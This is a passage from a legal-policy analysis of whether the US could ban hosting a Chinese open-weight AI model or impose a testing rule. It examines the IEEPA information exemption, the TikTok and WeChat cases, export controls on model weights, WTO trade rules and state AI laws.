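Courts might still uphold the ban, because judges defer heavily to Congress on national security and the Supreme Court has said that a law need not address every part of a problem at once. If courts decide that model weights are not speech, most of these objections disappear, apart from those based on users' rights. But Congress could defend a narrower ban much more easily if it covered services that send Americans' data to China or the use of Chinese models in power grids. The government has the most freedom when it is the customer. Even Atlantic Council commentary opposed to a general ban says that federal agencies have wide latitude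 to choose which AI products they buy.

### The exemption for information

A president who wanted a hosting ban quickly would probably turn to the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the 1977 law that is the basis for most American sanctions. Under IEEPA, a president who has declared a national emergency over a foreign threat can block dealings in property in which a foreign country or person has an interest.

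IEEPA couldn't support a testing rule for every capable model, because some of those models, such as Anthropic's, aren't foreign property. The Supreme Court also read the statute narrowly in February 2026, when it held that IEEPA doesn't authorize tariffs. The testing rule therefore needs some other authority, almost certainly a new law.

The difficulty for the hosting ban is an exemption that Congress added to IEEPA in 1988 and widened in 1994. The president may not use the law to regulate, "directly or indirectly", the import or export of information or informational materials in any format. The statute's examples include publications, films, photographs, compact disks and artworks.

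Trump tried to use IEEPA against TikTok in August 2020. Federal judges in Washington and Pennsylvania blocked the restrictions before they took effect, finding that they probably exceeded his authority. The government argued that it was regulating business transactions with TikTok, not the videos. The judges answered that shutting down the service would at least indirectly stop Americans from exchanging videos with people abroad, and Congress had ruled out indirect regulation too.

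A San Francisco judge ruled for users of WeChat, the Chinese messaging app, on different grounds. She found that they had raised serious First Amendment questions, because many Chinese-speaking Americans had no real substitute for the app. She noted that the government had narrower options, such as keeping WeChat off official devices. These were all preliminary rulings by trial courts, and President Biden withdrew the orders in 2021 before any appeals court settled the issues.

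Whether the exemption covers weights is undecided. Those who think it does can point out that K3 is a data file, that the format doesn't matter, and that Moonshot has already published it. The government can respond that people use the file as a tool, and that the 2020 rulings protected users' videos and messages, not TikTok's software. Treasury's sanctions regulations generally limit the exemption to material that already exists at the time of a transaction. Under that limit, the published weights would have a better claim than Moonshot's paid service, which generates new answers on request.

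The Commerce Department's supply-chain powers have the same weakness. Its ICTS rules rest on a 2019 executive order issued under IEEPA, so the department can't ban anything that the statute protects. It has used the rules against Kaspersky's antivirus software and the electronics in Chinese cars, which look little like publications. A freely downloadable model looks more like one, and a Commerce ban on hosting it would invite the first serious test of the exemption in this setting.

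Sanctions could have the same gap. If Treasury blocked Moonshot's property, Americans would have to stop paying the company, but they might still be free to download K3. A new sanctions law that used IEEPA's powers would probably include the exemption unless Congress said otherwise.

Congress can avoid the problem by writing a separate statute, as it did for TikTok in 2024. The TikTok law itself would not work for K3, because its general provisions cover applications with more than a million monthly users who create and share content with one another. A private chat with a model fits that description poorly, and a weights file is not an application.

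### Why published weights escape export controls

Export rules generally don't apply to technology and software already available to the public without restrictions. The reasons are partly practical, since a licence requirement can't keep foreigners from reading what anyone can download, and partly constitutional. Even the encryption rules exempted printed books. Commerce told the professor in the Sixth Circuit case that he could export a printed textbook chapter containing his code, but might need a licence for the electronic version.

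The government followed this principle the one time it wrote an export rule specifically for weights. In January 2025 the Biden administration required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (Perkins Coie, *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*), but it exempted open-weight models (Jenner & Block, *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*). On 13 May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule and told officials not to enforce it (Thompson Hine, *Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Rule*, 2025).

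The exclusion makes export controls a poor basis for either rule. Export controls don't apply when K3 enters the United States from abroad, and the exclusion would normally cover an American host that offers the published file to the world. The exclusion also helps explain why Commerce could act so quickly against Fable 5, whose weights Anthropic had never published.

Commerce can narrow the exclusion by regulation. It already does so for gun files ready to feed into a 3D printer, which stay controlled even after someone posts them online. The department could try something similar for the weights of models whose hacking ability exceeds a set threshold. An American developer would then need a licence before publishing those weights, and could challenge the requirement much as Bernstein did.

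### Trade rules

World Trade Organization (WTO) rules require two kinds of equal treatment. *National treatment* means treating foreign products or services no worse than similar domestic ones. *Most-favoured-nation* treatment means treating one member no worse than any other. For services, national treatment applies only in sectors a country has agreed to open, and the United States has made broad commitments on computer services. Access to a model through a website is fairly clearly a service, but members have never settled whether downloaded software is a good or a service, so it is unclear which agreement covers a file of model weights.

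The hosting ban would be hard to reconcile with either promise. It would treat China less favourably than France, because a French open-weight model could stay on American servers while a similar Chinese one could not. If Nvidia's comparable model could stay, the ban would also favour a domestic competitor.

The testing rule is easier to defend because it applies equally to everyone, but the WTO also considers a rule's effects. In 2009 the United States banned flavoured cigarettes except menthol. The banned clove cigarettes came mostly from Indonesia, while American companies made most of the menthol ones, and in 2012 the WTO's Appellate Body found that the ban discriminated against Indonesia. A law requiring developers to be able to shut their models down after release could fail in the same way if most of the open-weight models it excluded were Chinese. The United States would have to show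 that the distinction between open and closed models reflected a real difference in risk. It could reasonably argue that nobody can withdraw published weights, but that argument would be weaker if the law exempted American open models.

Secrecy would also cause problems under trade law, because WTO members are supposed to publish rules that affect trade, though they can withhold information whose release would damage their security. Foreign developers would need access to the test on the same terms as American ones, which an industry body run by their competitors might struggle to offer.

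For either rule, the United States could invoke the security exception. It lets a country take action that "it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in certain circumstances, including war or another "emergency in international relations". The United States says each country decides for itself when the exception applies. WTO panels have disagreed with this view since 2019, and in 2022 they rejected American security defences of steel tariffs and of a labelling rule for goods from Hong Kong.

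The United States appealed the steel and labelling rulings to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has had too few members to hear cases since December 2019, largely because Washington blocked appointments. The United States can therefore prevent a final ruling against it by appealing. Private companies can't enforce WTO rules in American courts either. China's practical remedy for a hosting ban would be to retaliate, as its commerce ministry has already threatened to do. A neutral test would give Beijing less of an excuse to retaliate and be easier for allied governments to copy.

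### What states can do

States can regulate safety within their borders even when their rules affect foreign companies. The frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois apply regardless of a developer's nationality, so they look much like ordinary consumer or environmental rules. The Supreme Court allowed something similar in 2023, when it upheld a California law on the treatment of pigs even though the law mostly affected farmers in other states. A state testing rule would still have to satisfy the First Amendment, which limits states as much as Congress.

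A state that singled out China would have a much weaker legal case, because foreign policy belongs to the federal government. In *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000), the Supreme Court struck down a Massachusetts law that penalised state contractors for doing business with Burma. Congress had given the president flexible powers over Burma, and the state's stricter policy interfered with them. In 2003 the Court blocked a California law on Holocaust-era insurance because it conflicted with the president's diplomacy. A state hosting ban could similarly interfere with federal talks with Beijing about AI.

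The closest example is Montana's 2023 ban on TikTok, which a federal judge blocked before it took effect. He found that it probably violated users' free speech rights, intruded on federal authority over foreign affairs and interfered with foreign commerce. State orders that keep DeepSeek off government devices are legally safer, because they protect the state's own data and don't punish anyone for dealing with China.

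Congress can override state AI laws, and some members have been trying to since 2025. Mintz describes a proposed moratorium on these laws that faced opposition in the Senate that June. The following month, senators voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill. In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with laws his administration considered burdensome. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, so the government has to persuade a court that the law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute.

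Congress had passed no general override by early December 2026, so the state frontier laws stood. The three-year bar in the Great American AI Act was still a draft. If Congress passed it without a federal testing rule, it would remove the origin-neutral rules that states have begun to write, and nothing would replace them for models like K3.
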